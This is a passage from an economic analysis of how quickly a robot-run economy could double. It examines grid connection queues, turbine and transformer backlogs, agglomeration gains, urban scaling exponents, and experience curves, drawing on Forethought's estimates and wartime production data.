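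Automated scheduling works best against queues caused by irregular arrivals. If unloading always takes the same time, the average wait halves, and if ships also arrive exactly on schedule, it disappears at any level of use below 100%. Storms and breakdowns would still cause some waiting, and scheduling cannot get sixteen ships a day through a port that can handle only ten.

A port that goes from operating 16 hours a day to 24 can handle 50% more ships. If it was running at 95% of capacity, the same traffic would now use 63%, and the average wait for a single berth would drop from 19 service times to 1.7. But in an economy that doubles every year, traffic would use up the extra capacity in seven months.

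Both methods can also reduce the number of trucks needed for long hauls. A truck that used to return empty can carry a load both ways, and one that used to stop at night can make twice as many trips. At best, these changes would cut the number of trucks needed per tonne-kilometre to a quarter, enough to offset four doublings of outward growth. They would reduce energy use and road wear by less, and the economy could not repeat them as it kept spreading outward.

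## Power connections and other infrastructure that lags demand

A robot economy might finish a factory and then have no electricity to run it. In the United States, a new power plant typically spends about five years getting connected to the grid, and a gas turbine takes about six years to arrive. Waits like these could slow growth a great deal, but the doubling time would lengthen as the economy grew only if the waits kept getting longer.

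### How a plant or factory joins the grid

Suppose a company wants to connect a 500-megawatt smelter, which would use about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. It applies to the grid operator, usually with a deposit and proof that it controls the site. Engineers then simulate the grid with the smelter attached to check whether any line would overload. If one would, the company may have to pay for a second line or a larger transformer, the machine that changes the voltage of electricity. After both sides sign a connection agreement, contractors order the equipment, build the upgrade and test it. A new power plant goes through the same steps, but the engineers check whether the grid can carry its output away.

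The study result for one project depends on the other projects in the queue. If ten projects share a $100 million line and five drop out, the remaining five owe $20 million each instead of $10 million. Some of them may then leave too, and the engineers have to repeat the study. Many grid operators now study projects in batches and ask for larger deposits, so that doubtful projects leave early.

### Real demand and requests on paper

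At the end of 2025, power plants and batteries with a total capacity of 2,061 gigawatts were waiting to connect to US grids. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published this figure in its latest annual report on the queues, which the American Public Power Association summarises. The country's existing power plants had a total capacity of only 1,280 gigawatts in 2023, according to PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023*.

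Developers will never build most of what is in the queue. Of the capacity they asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, 75% had been withdrawn, and 12% was still undecided. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. If today's queue fares like those older requests, between 270 and 515 gigawatts will eventually run, depending on how much of the undecided share is built.

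Queue sizes also depend heavily on grid operators' rules. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports that the queue at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, fell from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 in June 2026. PJM had closed its queue to new requests while it worked through the backlog. In the first round under its new rules, 715 projects totaling more than 200 gigawatts qualified for study.

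Texas has a separate queue for large users of electricity, which reached 474 gigawatts in 2026, about 90% of it for data centres (POWER Magazine, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Some companies request power at several sites but intend to build at only one, and state law now requires them to disclose duplicate requests. The head of the state's utility regulator expects that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, 2026). About 205 gigawatts had advanced far enough to qualify for the first batch study, still more than twice the record demand.

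Equipment sales are better evidence of real demand, because few companies would pay for a machine they didn't mean to use. Worldwide orders for gas turbines exceed 100 gigawatts a year, while factories can make only 60 to 70, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. Well-maintained used turbines sell for $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt, compared with $2 million to $2.5 million for new ones.

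### Longer waits for connections and equipment

Waits have risen for connections, transformers and turbines alike.

| Item | Earlier wait | Recent wait |
|---|---|---|
| US power plant, from application to operation | Under 2 years (2000–2007) | 5.5 years (2025), 4.8 years (first half of 2026) |
| Large transformer | About 1 year (2021) | 2.5 to 2.8 years (2025) |
| Gas turbine | About 2 years (2021) | Almost 5 years (2025), 6 years in the US (November 2026) |
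| Large transformer in Madhya Pradesh, India | 8 to 12 months | 18 to 24 months |

The early figure for power plants comes from an unsigned web summary, *US Interconnection Queue Status (2026)* (2026), and the recent ones come from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The transformer figures come from Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* and from the consultancy's 2025 survey, as reported by POWER Magazine. The turbine waits for 2021 and 2025 come from The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026), and the latest one comes from Reuters. The Indian figures come from Free Press Journal's *Madhya Pradesh's Power Infrastructure Push Slows*.

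Transformer waits have probably risen further since 2025. The investment bank Jefferies puts them at four to five years for Siemens Energy and three to four for Hitachi Energy, according to Financial Express' *Jefferies names 2 transformer stocks with up to 70% upside*. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that GE Vernova is taking reservations for turbines to be delivered in 2031. Penrod (2026) puts Siemens' backlog at nearly 70 gigawatts in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. Together, the 116-gigawatt and 70-gigawatt backlogs equal almost three years of the world's gas turbine output.

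### How much a constant delay slows growth

Suppose a robot economy would grow at a rate g0 if every new machine started work at once. If machines instead wait L years, those that start work today come from an economy that was smaller by a factor of exp(gL), so the actual growth rate g satisfies

g × exp(gL) = g0

If the economy would grow at a rate of 0.79 per year with no wait, a half-year wait lowers that rate to about 0.59. A one-year wait gives a doubling time of 1.4 years, and a five-year wait gives 2.9 years. Each extra year of waiting slows growth by less than the one before, because a delay matters less when the economy is growing slowly.

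*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies separate waits to equipment and to buildings and other structures. Its yearly growth rates are as follows.

| Wait for equipment | No wait for buildings | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

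Buildings make up about half of the capital, so a wait for buildings costs about as much growth as an equal wait for equipment.

These waits are averages over everything that goes into a project. If a factory takes six months to build, the first load of concrete sits idle for six months and the last machine hardly at all, so the average wait is about three months. A month spent waiting for a grid connection adds more to the average than a month of construction does, because the whole finished factory stands idle.

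Developers can spend five years in a connection queue without leaving much capital idle, because applying costs little and they can put off building until the connection is nearly ready. But it is difficult to know how much power to request. In an economy that doubles every year, developers applying five years ahead would have to request 32 times as much power as the economy uses now.

### Whether the delays grow with the economy

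The table uses the delay formula to show what happens if a half-year wait for all capital grows by a fixed percentage with each doubling.

| Increase in the wait per doubling | Wait after ten doublings | Doubling time by then | Average scale exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 years | 1.2 years | 0 |
| 10% | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | −0.04 |
| 25% | 4.7 years | 2.8 years | −0.12 |
| 100% | 512 years | 79 years | −0.61 |

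The US connection record looks worse than the bottom row. The typical wait more than doubled between the early 2000s and 2025, while generating capacity grew by only about 60%. But the size of the grid probably wasn't the cause, because requests grew far faster than the grid. By the end of 2023, the queue was about eight times as large as in 2014. The median wait then fell from 5.5 years to 4.8 in the first half of 2026, although the grid had not shrunk. The improvement may not last, since half a year of data may partly reflect which projects happened to finish.

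China has built its grid much faster. By official figures, its generating capacity rose from about 320 gigawatts in 2000 to 3,350 in 2024, more than three doublings. It added about 430 gigawatts in 2024, compared with roughly 50 in the United States. State companies plan many of the power plants and lines together, which leaves less room for speculative connection requests. Still, in 2016 China wasted about 17% of the electricity its wind farms could have produced, partly because it lacked the lines to carry it. By 2024, the share had fallen to about 4%, even though total generating capacity had doubled since 2016.

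Transformers are a better example of how rapid growth affects suppliers. US demand for the units that connect power plants to the grid rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, or almost two doublings in six years, according to pv magazine (2026). Waits for large transformers more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. The head of Madhya Pradesh's transmission company attributes the shortage there to demand growing faster than production, rather than to a fall in production.

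The evidence therefore suggests that waits lengthen when demand exceeds supply, whatever the size of the economy. Waits wouldn't have to keep getting longer in a robot economy. If turbine makers always had enough capacity for the orders of two years earlier, buyers would wait two years in every doubling. At present, makers are falling further behind. If they receive orders for 100 gigawatts a year and deliver 65, the wait grows by about six months each year. Jefferies expects global capacity of about 87 gigawatts in 2028 and demand of 129.

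### Paperwork, physical work and cautious suppliers

Most of the wait for a US grid connection comes before the connection agreement is signed. Berkeley Lab finds that the median time from application to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025, while the time from application to operation was just over five. Much of the time before signing goes on studies, repeated studies and negotiations over who pays.

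Political decisions can also delay connections. On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, halted its batch study until the audit was finished, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a warning from the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. In September, Abbott extended the halt to state permits, though the environmental regulator resumed normal reviews in November. By 3 December, 95% of projects had answered the audit's questions, and ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).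 The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has also promised a moratorium.

A single pause would not change later doubling times, but opposition could grow with the economy as industry takes more of a region's land, water and power. Abbott cited the size of the queue as one reason for the audit. If each doubling brought a longer review, political delays could lengthen doubling times even without engineering limits.

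The physical work takes much less time than current waits suggest. Large transformers took about a year to arrive in 2021, and even that probably included some time in a queue. Most of a three-year wait today is therefore spent waiting for production to start. But expanding production also takes physical work. Transformer cores need a special steel that only one company makes in the United States, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Hitachi Energy's new transformer insulation factory in Ontario is under construction and due to be completed in 2028, according to T&D World's *Powering the Grid*.

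Suppliers also have reason to fear that a boom won't last. GE and Siemens each cut thousands of jobs in their power businesses in 2017, after orders for gas turbines slumped. The risk is greater for long-lived equipment. Jefferies' industry expert says large transformers can last up to 60 years. An economy that doubles every year needs new transformers at a yearly rate of about 69% of its existing stock. If growth stopped, yearly replacements would amount to less than 2% of the stock, and transformer factories would lose about 98% of their sales.

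Buyers can take on some of this risk by paying in advance. Suppliers in a robot economy would also need less confidence in long-term demand, since a factory that paid for itself within two years would be worth building even if demand collapsed in the third year.

### Ways to avoid the wait

Companies can skip the connection queue by generating their own power. Texas projects that do this off the main grid could also avoid Abbott's pause. But an off-grid gas plant still needs turbines. The data-centre company Crusoe has ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, with a total capacity of 650 megawatts, and other developers install more than a hundred small turbines at one site. These purchases help individual companies, but an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus told Reuters that used equipment is unlikely to offset a meaningful share of the delays.

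Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine shortage. Binder's economy grows more slowly on them than on fossil fuels (0.45 against 0.79 per year), but by the delay formula, fossil power loses that advantage if waiting for it leaves capital idle for an average of 15 months. With longer waits for turbines, a robot economy would grow faster on solar power, provided that it could run factories mainly by day or build more storage.

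The existing grid can serve more users if they reduce their demand at peak times. Power systems have to meet the year's highest peaks, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand, about 10% of the peak, if the new users cut their annual consumption by an average of 0.25%. Batteries could supply the users during those cuts. But this spare capacity can be used only once, and an economy that doubles every year grows by 10% in seven weeks.

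Faster studies could have a more lasting effect. US projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024, so operators are identifying weak projects sooner. AI engineers could speed up the studies further, and if their number grew with the economy, twice as many applications need not take longer to study. Developers would still have to commit to their projects, because a study is of little use if half the projects it covers are withdrawn.

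Robot construction crews could work around the clock. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that they could finish large structures in three to six months, for an average wait of two to three months. Robots could also staff transformer and turbine factories, which struggle to find skilled workers. With average waits of three months for both buildings and equipment, the economy in Binder's model grows at 0.66 per year and doubles in just over a year. To keep that pace, grid equipment factories would also have to double their capacity every year. Jefferies forecasts that turbine makers will take nearly five years to double theirs.

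## Gains from industrial concentration

Crowding factories together can make them more productive, although it also slows trucks and overloads power lines. Economists call these productivity gains *agglomeration economies*. If the gains increased every time a robot economy doubled, they would offset some of the drawbacks of size.

### Why firms pay high rents

Many machine tool makers build their factories in expensive industrial cities, even though they sell all over the country and could build where land and labour are cheap. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) cites evidence that natural advantages such as a harbour can't fully explain this, and reviews other possible explanations.

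Factories are more productive near other factories partly because they can share suppliers. A region with fifty robot factories can keep a specialist in gear-grinding machines busy, which a town with only one can't, so a broken grinder in the region is running again in hours instead of days. A large city also has a larger labour market, so a firm with an unusual vacancy is more likely to find the right person, and a worker who loses a job can find another without moving. Firms also learn from their neighbours, often by hiring their engineers. Rents rise until they absorb much of the advantage, as Ricardo argued they do on the best farmland.

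### Stronger firms or better places

Firms in large cities could be more productive only because tougher competition has driven weaker firms out of business. If so, doubling a district of identical robot factories would not make each factory more productive, because there would be no weak factories to remove.

In *The Productivity Advantages of Large Cities*, Combes, Duranton and colleagues (2012) tested whether firms in big cities are more productive because competition drives out the weakest or because the city itself helps firms. If competition is the reason, big cities should have the same range of productivity as small towns, but with the low end cut off. If the city itself helps, the whole range should move up. They compared French business sites in areas with above-median and below-median job density, and found that the range moved up with almost no sign of a cut. Sites in the denser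 areas were 9.7% more productive on average, and the gain was larger for more productive sites, at 4.8% at the bottom quartile and 14.4% at the top. The method can't separate the effect of neighbours from that of a good natural site, though Combes and colleagues cite other work suggesting that natural advantages explain little of the difference.

Across all 341 French areas, productivity rises with the 0.025th power of job density, or 1.7% per doubling. Combes and colleagues report that exponents for city size in the wider literature range from 0.02 to 0.10, or 1.4% to 7.2% per doubling. Because a robot economy's growth rate is proportional to its productivity, these values can be used directly as scale exponents.

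### Counties that won or lost a large plant

Greenstone and colleagues studied how the opening of a large plant affects the productivity of factories already in the county. Companies choose counties that already suit them, so a comparison with ordinary counties would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each chosen county with the one or two that had narrowly lost the plant, as reported in the corporate property magazine *Site Selection*. In the seven years before 47 such openings, the productivity of existing factories followed similar trends in the winning and losing counties. Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties were 12% more productive than those in the losing ones.

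The result varied widely from place to place. Of the 45 cases that Greenstone and colleagues could report separately, 27 showed a gain, and nine of the other 18 showed a statistically significant loss. The 12% figure also gives more weight to large factories. When every factory counts equally, the gain after five years is less than 1% and could easily be zero, although they warn that this version of their model may be faulty.

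This estimate can't sensibly be converted into a gain per doubling. By the paper's dollar figures, the new plant's output was roughly an eighth of the existing factories' output. If the extra size alone had made those factories 12% more productive, productivity would nearly double each time local industry doubled, far more than the other estimates imply. The new plants probably brought methods and people that the existing factories lacked. The gain was larger in industries that often exchanged workers with the new plant's industry or used similar technology. Buying from the new plant's industry or selling to it made little difference.

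### Urban scaling

Another line of research compares whole cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, fitted the formula

Y = Y0 × N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is something the city has or produces, and Y0 is a constant. If β is 1, Y grows in proportion to population. They found values close to 1 for housing and jobs, but 1.12 for total wages and 1.27 for new patents in the United States. A US city twice as large therefore has about 9% higher wages and 21% more patents per person. In Germany, the exponent was 0.83 for road surface and 0.87 for the length of electrical cables, so a city twice the size needs 11% less road and 9% less cable per person.

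Bettencourt and colleagues also built a growth model on these exponents. In it, growth accelerates towards infinity if a city's resources rise faster than its population, and levels off if they rise more slowly. If upkeep is ignored, β − 1 in their model corresponds to the scale exponent, so the wage figure would give +0.12.

Other researchers doubt that the exponents are reliable. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013), Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues drew the boundaries of English and Welsh cities in more than 20,000 ways, varying the population density and share of commuters an area needed to count as part of a city. Total income grew in proportion to population under every definition. Patents grew faster than population among cities of at least 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000, the researchers could not rule out proportional growth. Cambridge, a mid-sized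 city with a famous university, produced far more patents than its size would suggest.

*The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) calls it a serious problem that some exponents move from one side of 1 to the other when city boundaries change. Cities of the same size also differ greatly, and *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) argues that the estimated exponent depends sensitively on how the statistical model treats that variation.

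### Large cities and growing cities

Even a reliable comparison of large and small cities might not show what happens when one city grows. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, used income data for 381 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019, with fixed boundaries and nationwide trends removed. The exponent is 1.071 when cities are compared with each other, but 1.013 ± 0.040 when the same cities are followed over time, so the gain from growth could be zero. Kirkley suggests that productive people and businesses move to large cities, which makes those cities richer without size being the cause.

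Using the same kind of data, Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) reach a very different figure in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, where a 1% rise in a US city's population goes with a 4% to 5% rise in total wages. But they don't remove nationwide trends, so most of this rise is probably wage growth across the whole country rather than a gain from city size.

| Source | What doubles | Exponent of the gain | Gain per doubling |
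|---|---|---|---|
| Combes and colleagues, French areas | Job density | 0.025 | 1.7% in productivity |
| Combes and colleagues, range in the literature | City size | 0.02 to 0.10 | 1.4% to 7.2% in productivity |
| Bettencourt and colleagues | Population, comparing cities | 0.12 | 8.7% in wages per person |
| Kirkley | Population, comparing cities | 0.071 | 5.0% in income per person |
| Kirkley | Population, following each city | 0.013 | 0.9% in income per person |

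The French figures are lower than the American wage figures partly because they measure output from the same inputs, whereas wages are higher in large cities partly because workers there have more education and living costs more. The figure for growing cities is the smallest, and it is the closest to what a robot economy would experience as it expanded. However, removing nationwide trends also removes any benefit that all cities share, such as an invention made in Boston and used everywhere.

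### What crowding costs

For residents, higher rents can cancel the gain in wages. In *The economic effects of density*, Ahlfeldt and Pietrostefani collected 347 estimates from 180 studies. They calculate that, for a typical city in a rich country, a 1% increase in density is worth $280 per person in higher wages over the long run but adds $485 to rents. Rent is partly a transfer to landlords, so the city as a whole loses less than its tenants do.

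The costs of living in a city, mainly housing and travel, also rise faster with population when the city is already large. In later work on French house and land prices, Combes, Duranton and Laurent Gobillon estimated that doubling the population raises these costs by about 2% in a city of 100,000 people and about 6% in one the size of Paris (elasticities of 0.03 and 0.08). The productivity gains per doubling fall in a similar range.

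Duranton and Turner's estimates imply that traffic gets worse even when a city builds roads as fast as it adds people. Pollution can also rise with size. In a simple model of city air, wind picks up smoke all the way across the built-up area. If a city doubles at constant density, it becomes 41% wider, and the air on the downwind side becomes 41% dirtier.

Robots don't need homes and don't commute, so a robot economy would avoid much of this. It would still have crowded freight routes, and people living downwind of its factories would object to the smoke.

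### Which gains robots would keep

A robot factory would gain little from being near a large labour market, because it could load the software for an unusual skill anywhere. Chance meetings between engineers would matter less too, because a firm could send an improved design to all its plants the day it was finished. Rival firms would still keep secrets from each other, but a firm wouldn't necessarily learn its rival's secrets by moving next door if no employees changed jobs.

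The gains that Greenstone and colleagues measured came mainly through shared workers and similar technology. They found little evidence of gains through the link between suppliers and customers, which is the one a robot economy would still need. This weakens the case for applying their result to robots.

Distance still matters for physical parts. A supplier across the road avoids the cost of leaving parts idle at sea for weeks. Nearby suppliers save even more time when engineers are developing something new. Suppose a new gearbox needs twenty rounds of making and testing. If each round takes two days with a local supplier, the work takes 40 days. If each takes two weeks with an overseas supplier, it takes 280. An economy that doubles every year would grow by 8% in the first case and 70% in the second before the gearbox was ready.

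Sharing infrastructure saves capital. Public infrastructure and power utilities make up about a fifth of the capital in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If each doubling of a cluster reduced the infrastructure needed per factory by 10%, as the German road and cable figures suggest, the economy would need 2% less capital for the same output. That gives an exponent of about +0.03 at first. But large cities probably need less road and cable per person because people live closer together, so a cluster that only spread outward would save much less.

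### Robot makers in China

China's robot industry shows how useful nearby suppliers can be. One of its main centres is the Yangtze delta, where the robot maker Unitree is based in Hangzhou, the gear maker Leaderdrive is in Suzhou, and Tesla has a car plant in Shanghai. A truck can drive between any two of these cities in a few hours.

The parts most likely to limit production are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that existing reducer factories could supply about 500,000 a year. They expect Chinese firms to expand this supply quickly. Chinese reducer makers share industrial clusters with robot assemblers and customers, and Denain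 and Rivière argue that this lets these makers improve their products far faster than Japan's established but more dispersed makers.

Chinese firms have also cut prices sharply. Four-legged robots now start at about $1,600, and Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. Denain and Rivière also note that Chinese suppliers accept lower profits and invest aggressively, so clustering can't explain all of the price difference. They don't measure how much of the advantage comes from clustering.

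China also builds factories faster. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, while similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. If capital sits idle for half the construction time on average, applying the slower pace to everything in a robot economy would lengthen its doubling time from about 1.1 years to 1.4. Planning rules and the construction industry may explain more of this difference than clusters do. Whatever the cause, an economy that already builds factories in eight months would gain no further speed by building at the same pace in the next district.

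### Growing without getting denser

Most of these gains depend on how close together firms are. If an economy doubles its factories on the same land, each factory has twice as many neighbours within an hour's drive, but if the land doubles too, each has about as many as before, except that factories near the old edge of the district gain some.

Cities have often grown in the second way. Marquis and Barthelemy report that as individual cities grow, their built-up area rises roughly in line with their population, although some add less land per person after a certain point. This may be another reason Kirkley found so little gain in income from growth.

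A robot economy could get denser for a while. Suppose the coastal district starts at a quarter of its optimal density, and each doubling of density raises productivity by 3.5%. During the first two doublings, the economy fills the district's empty plots and productivity rises by 7%, which cuts a one-year doubling time to about eleven months. During the next eight, it builds copies of the district along the coast, with no further gain in productivity. Over all ten doublings, the average exponent relating productivity to the economy's size is only +0.01.

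To sustain the gain through all ten doublings, the owners would have to fit a thousand times as much industry on the same land. Congestion would probably stop them long before then, and the solar panels for that much industry couldn't fit at all. Copying districts could still help if the larger market supported new kinds of supplier, such as a plant that makes one rare bearing for a hundred districts. But that plant would be far from most of its customers, so each district would have to weigh a cheaper bearing against a longer wait.

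## Falling costs from experience and larger plants

Builders get more practice each time they copy a district, even though copying doesn't make it denser. For many manufactured products, unit costs have fallen as the total number made has grown. If the unit costs of a robot economy's machines fell in the same way, each year's output would build more of them and doubling times would shrink.

### The experience curve

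An *experience curve* relates the cost of a product to the total quantity ever made. The usual formula, which *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies to parts of fusion plants, is

Y = aX^b

where X is the number of units made so far, Y is the cost per unit, a is the cost of the first unit and b is negative. Every doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b. The *learning rate*, the percentage by which the cost falls per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^b.

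A learning rate of 20% makes b about −0.32. If a robot costs $100,000 after its makers have built a thousand, it costs $80,000 after two thousand, $64,000 after four thousand and about $51,000 after eight thousand. The cost halves with just over three doublings of cumulative production.

If all capital became 20% cheaper to make each time the economy doubled, the growth rate would rise by 25% per doubling, a scale exponent of +0.32. If the first doubling took one year, the next would take 0.8 years, then 0.64, then 0.51. An infinite series of such doublings would take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years in total.

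Like any positive exponent, this one must stop applying before growth becomes infinite. The twentieth doubling would take five days and the sixtieth about a minute, but concrete needs days to harden. Under the formula, costs can also fall towards zero, although every machine takes some material and energy to make.

### Forethought's extrapolation

Forethought bases its case for acceleration on experience curves. It argues that robots would multiply at a constant rate if technology didn't change, and that this rate would double if robots became twice as easy to make. The speed-up therefore depends on how many times output has to double before costs halve. Forethought found no trustworthy data on robots, so it collected figures for other industries. The table lists these figures and adds the learning rates and scale exponents they imply.

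| Sector | Doublings needed to halve costs | Learning rate | Scale exponent if all capital followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% | 0.1 to 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% | 0.4 to 1 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 0.33 |
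| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97% | 5 |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% | 1 |

Forethought chooses one to five doublings, but some products in the table need ten, so the table would also support a slower pace. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy measure research spending instead of units produced, so they apply only if research spending doubles whenever the number of robots does. ARK Invest, an investment firm, does not provide the data behind its robot figure.

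Forethought then extends these rates to its ceiling of a hundred trillion humanoids. Depending on the rate, a doubling time of one year falls to days, hours or a fraction of a second by then. Forethought checks these results against animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it considers doubling times of days or weeks a reasonable limit. But a robot economy would also have to build chip plants, which flies can't do, so flies are weak evidence about how fast an economy could copy itself.

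A more serious problem is that Forethought counts only humanoids, which are still very rare. At Forethought's ceiling, the robots would use about 500 times as much energy as the world uses now. If the mines, mills and power stations behind them grew in proportion to energy use, they would double only about nine more times, compared with thirty for humanoids. People have made steel and concrete in huge quantities for over a century, so a robot economy would have to get very large before it added much to that experience.

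| Doublings needed to halve costs | Doubling time at the ceiling, counting humanoids | Counting all industry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 9 hours | 7 weeks |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 17 hours |

AI engineers might learn more from each unit than people do. If they learned ten times as much, the effect would be like making ten times as many units, which at a 20% learning rate cuts costs by about half. This gain would come only once, and costs would then keep falling by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, as before.

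### When one kind of capital improves slowly

Forethought warns that a type of capital with a poor experience curve could hold back growth if nothing with a better curve can replace it. Suppose half an economy's capital is machinery, which gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, and the other half is buildings. Every factory needs both in fixed proportions. If the first doubling takes a year, later doublings take the following times.

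| Doubling | Buildings also get 20% cheaper | Buildings get 5% cheaper | Buildings never get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 4.9 months | 7.3 months | 8.5 months |
| Tenth | 1.6 months | 4.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Thirtieth | 14 hours | 6 weeks | 6 months |

If buildings never get cheaper, the doubling time cannot fall below six months, even if machinery is free. After ten doublings, buildings make up 90% of the cost of new capital. The scale exponent averages +0.09 over those doublings instead of +0.32.

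A learning rate of 5% is realistic for some inputs. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013), a plan for a particle accelerator, gives a typical range of 4% to 7% for raw materials. For one component, the planners assumed that labour costs would fall by 10% per doubling and material costs by 5%.

Buildings are a plausible bottleneck, since they make up about half of the capital in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson report that output per worker in US construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Planning rules may explain part of the decline, and robots could assemble standard sections made in factories. But there is little reason in this record to expect construction costs to fall by 20% per doubling.

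### Bombers and cargo ships

The best-known experience curve comes from aircraft. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright plotted the cost and labour needed to build an aircraft against its place in the production sequence. Labour fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* notes that Wright's data covered fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) explains that on such a curve the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

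Wright thought costs fell because workers became more skilled, design changes disrupted them less often, and factories spread machine setup time over more aircraft. Better tooling also let less skilled people do the work. Only some of these gains come from practice, and Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

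Savings in labour can be much larger than savings in total cost. At the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, the labour needed for each airframe fell by 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid fell by only 40% between the first and last aircraft of the production version, from $242,200 to $144,824. Mishina explains that materials made up most of the cost of an aircraft. The price fell by about 4% with each doubling of the number of aircraft built, or 9% if that number includes 134 earlier B-17s. The aircraft also improved, so these figures somewhat understate the progress.

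Some of the labour savings also came from using more equipment. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected new data on investment in the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. Including that investment changed the estimated learning rate. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, he found that extra capital explained most of the rise in output per worker. He also found evidence that part of the gain came from building worse ships.

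Replacing workers with equipment, as US industry has done since 1947, doesn't help a robot economy grow. An experience curve measured in labour hours, or in dollars when wages are a large part of costs, can therefore fall steeply while machines become no better at copying themselves.

### Whether output or time lowers costs

An experience curve can also appear when experience has no effect. Suppose that outside inventions lower the cost of a product by 5% a year. The price falls with the cost, and people buy 1% more for every 1% fall in price. Growing incomes add another 5% a year to sales. Output then grows by 10% a year and doubles every seven years, during which the cost falls by 29%. Anyone who plotted cost against cumulative output would find a learning rate of 29%. But if a government doubled cumulative output within a year, the cost would fall by only 5%.

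Most industrial data cannot distinguish these explanations. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of cost and output data for each of 62 technologies. They fitted several formulas to the early years of each series and used them to predict later costs. Wright's law, in which costs fall with cumulative output, gave the best predictions. Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, was almost as good. Output of most of the products had grown roughly exponentially, which makes the two formulas predict nearly the same costs.

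Later tests did not settle the question. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate than the other formula, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence that performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, which suggests that progress depends more on time than on effort.

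Research could also lower costs independently of production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes formulas with separate learning rates for production and research spending, but notes analysts seldom have enough data to use them. A robot economy could expand production and research together, though research may become less productive as the easier discoveries run out.

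The Second World War provides a better test, because armies bought what they needed with little regard to price, and output rose and then fell instead of growing exponentially. Lafond and colleagues used 152 monthly series of labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles, unit costs at two dates for 523 military products, and contract prices for branches of the US War Department. They estimated how much of the decline in costs came from experience and how much came with time.

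| Data | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of total decline that came with time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

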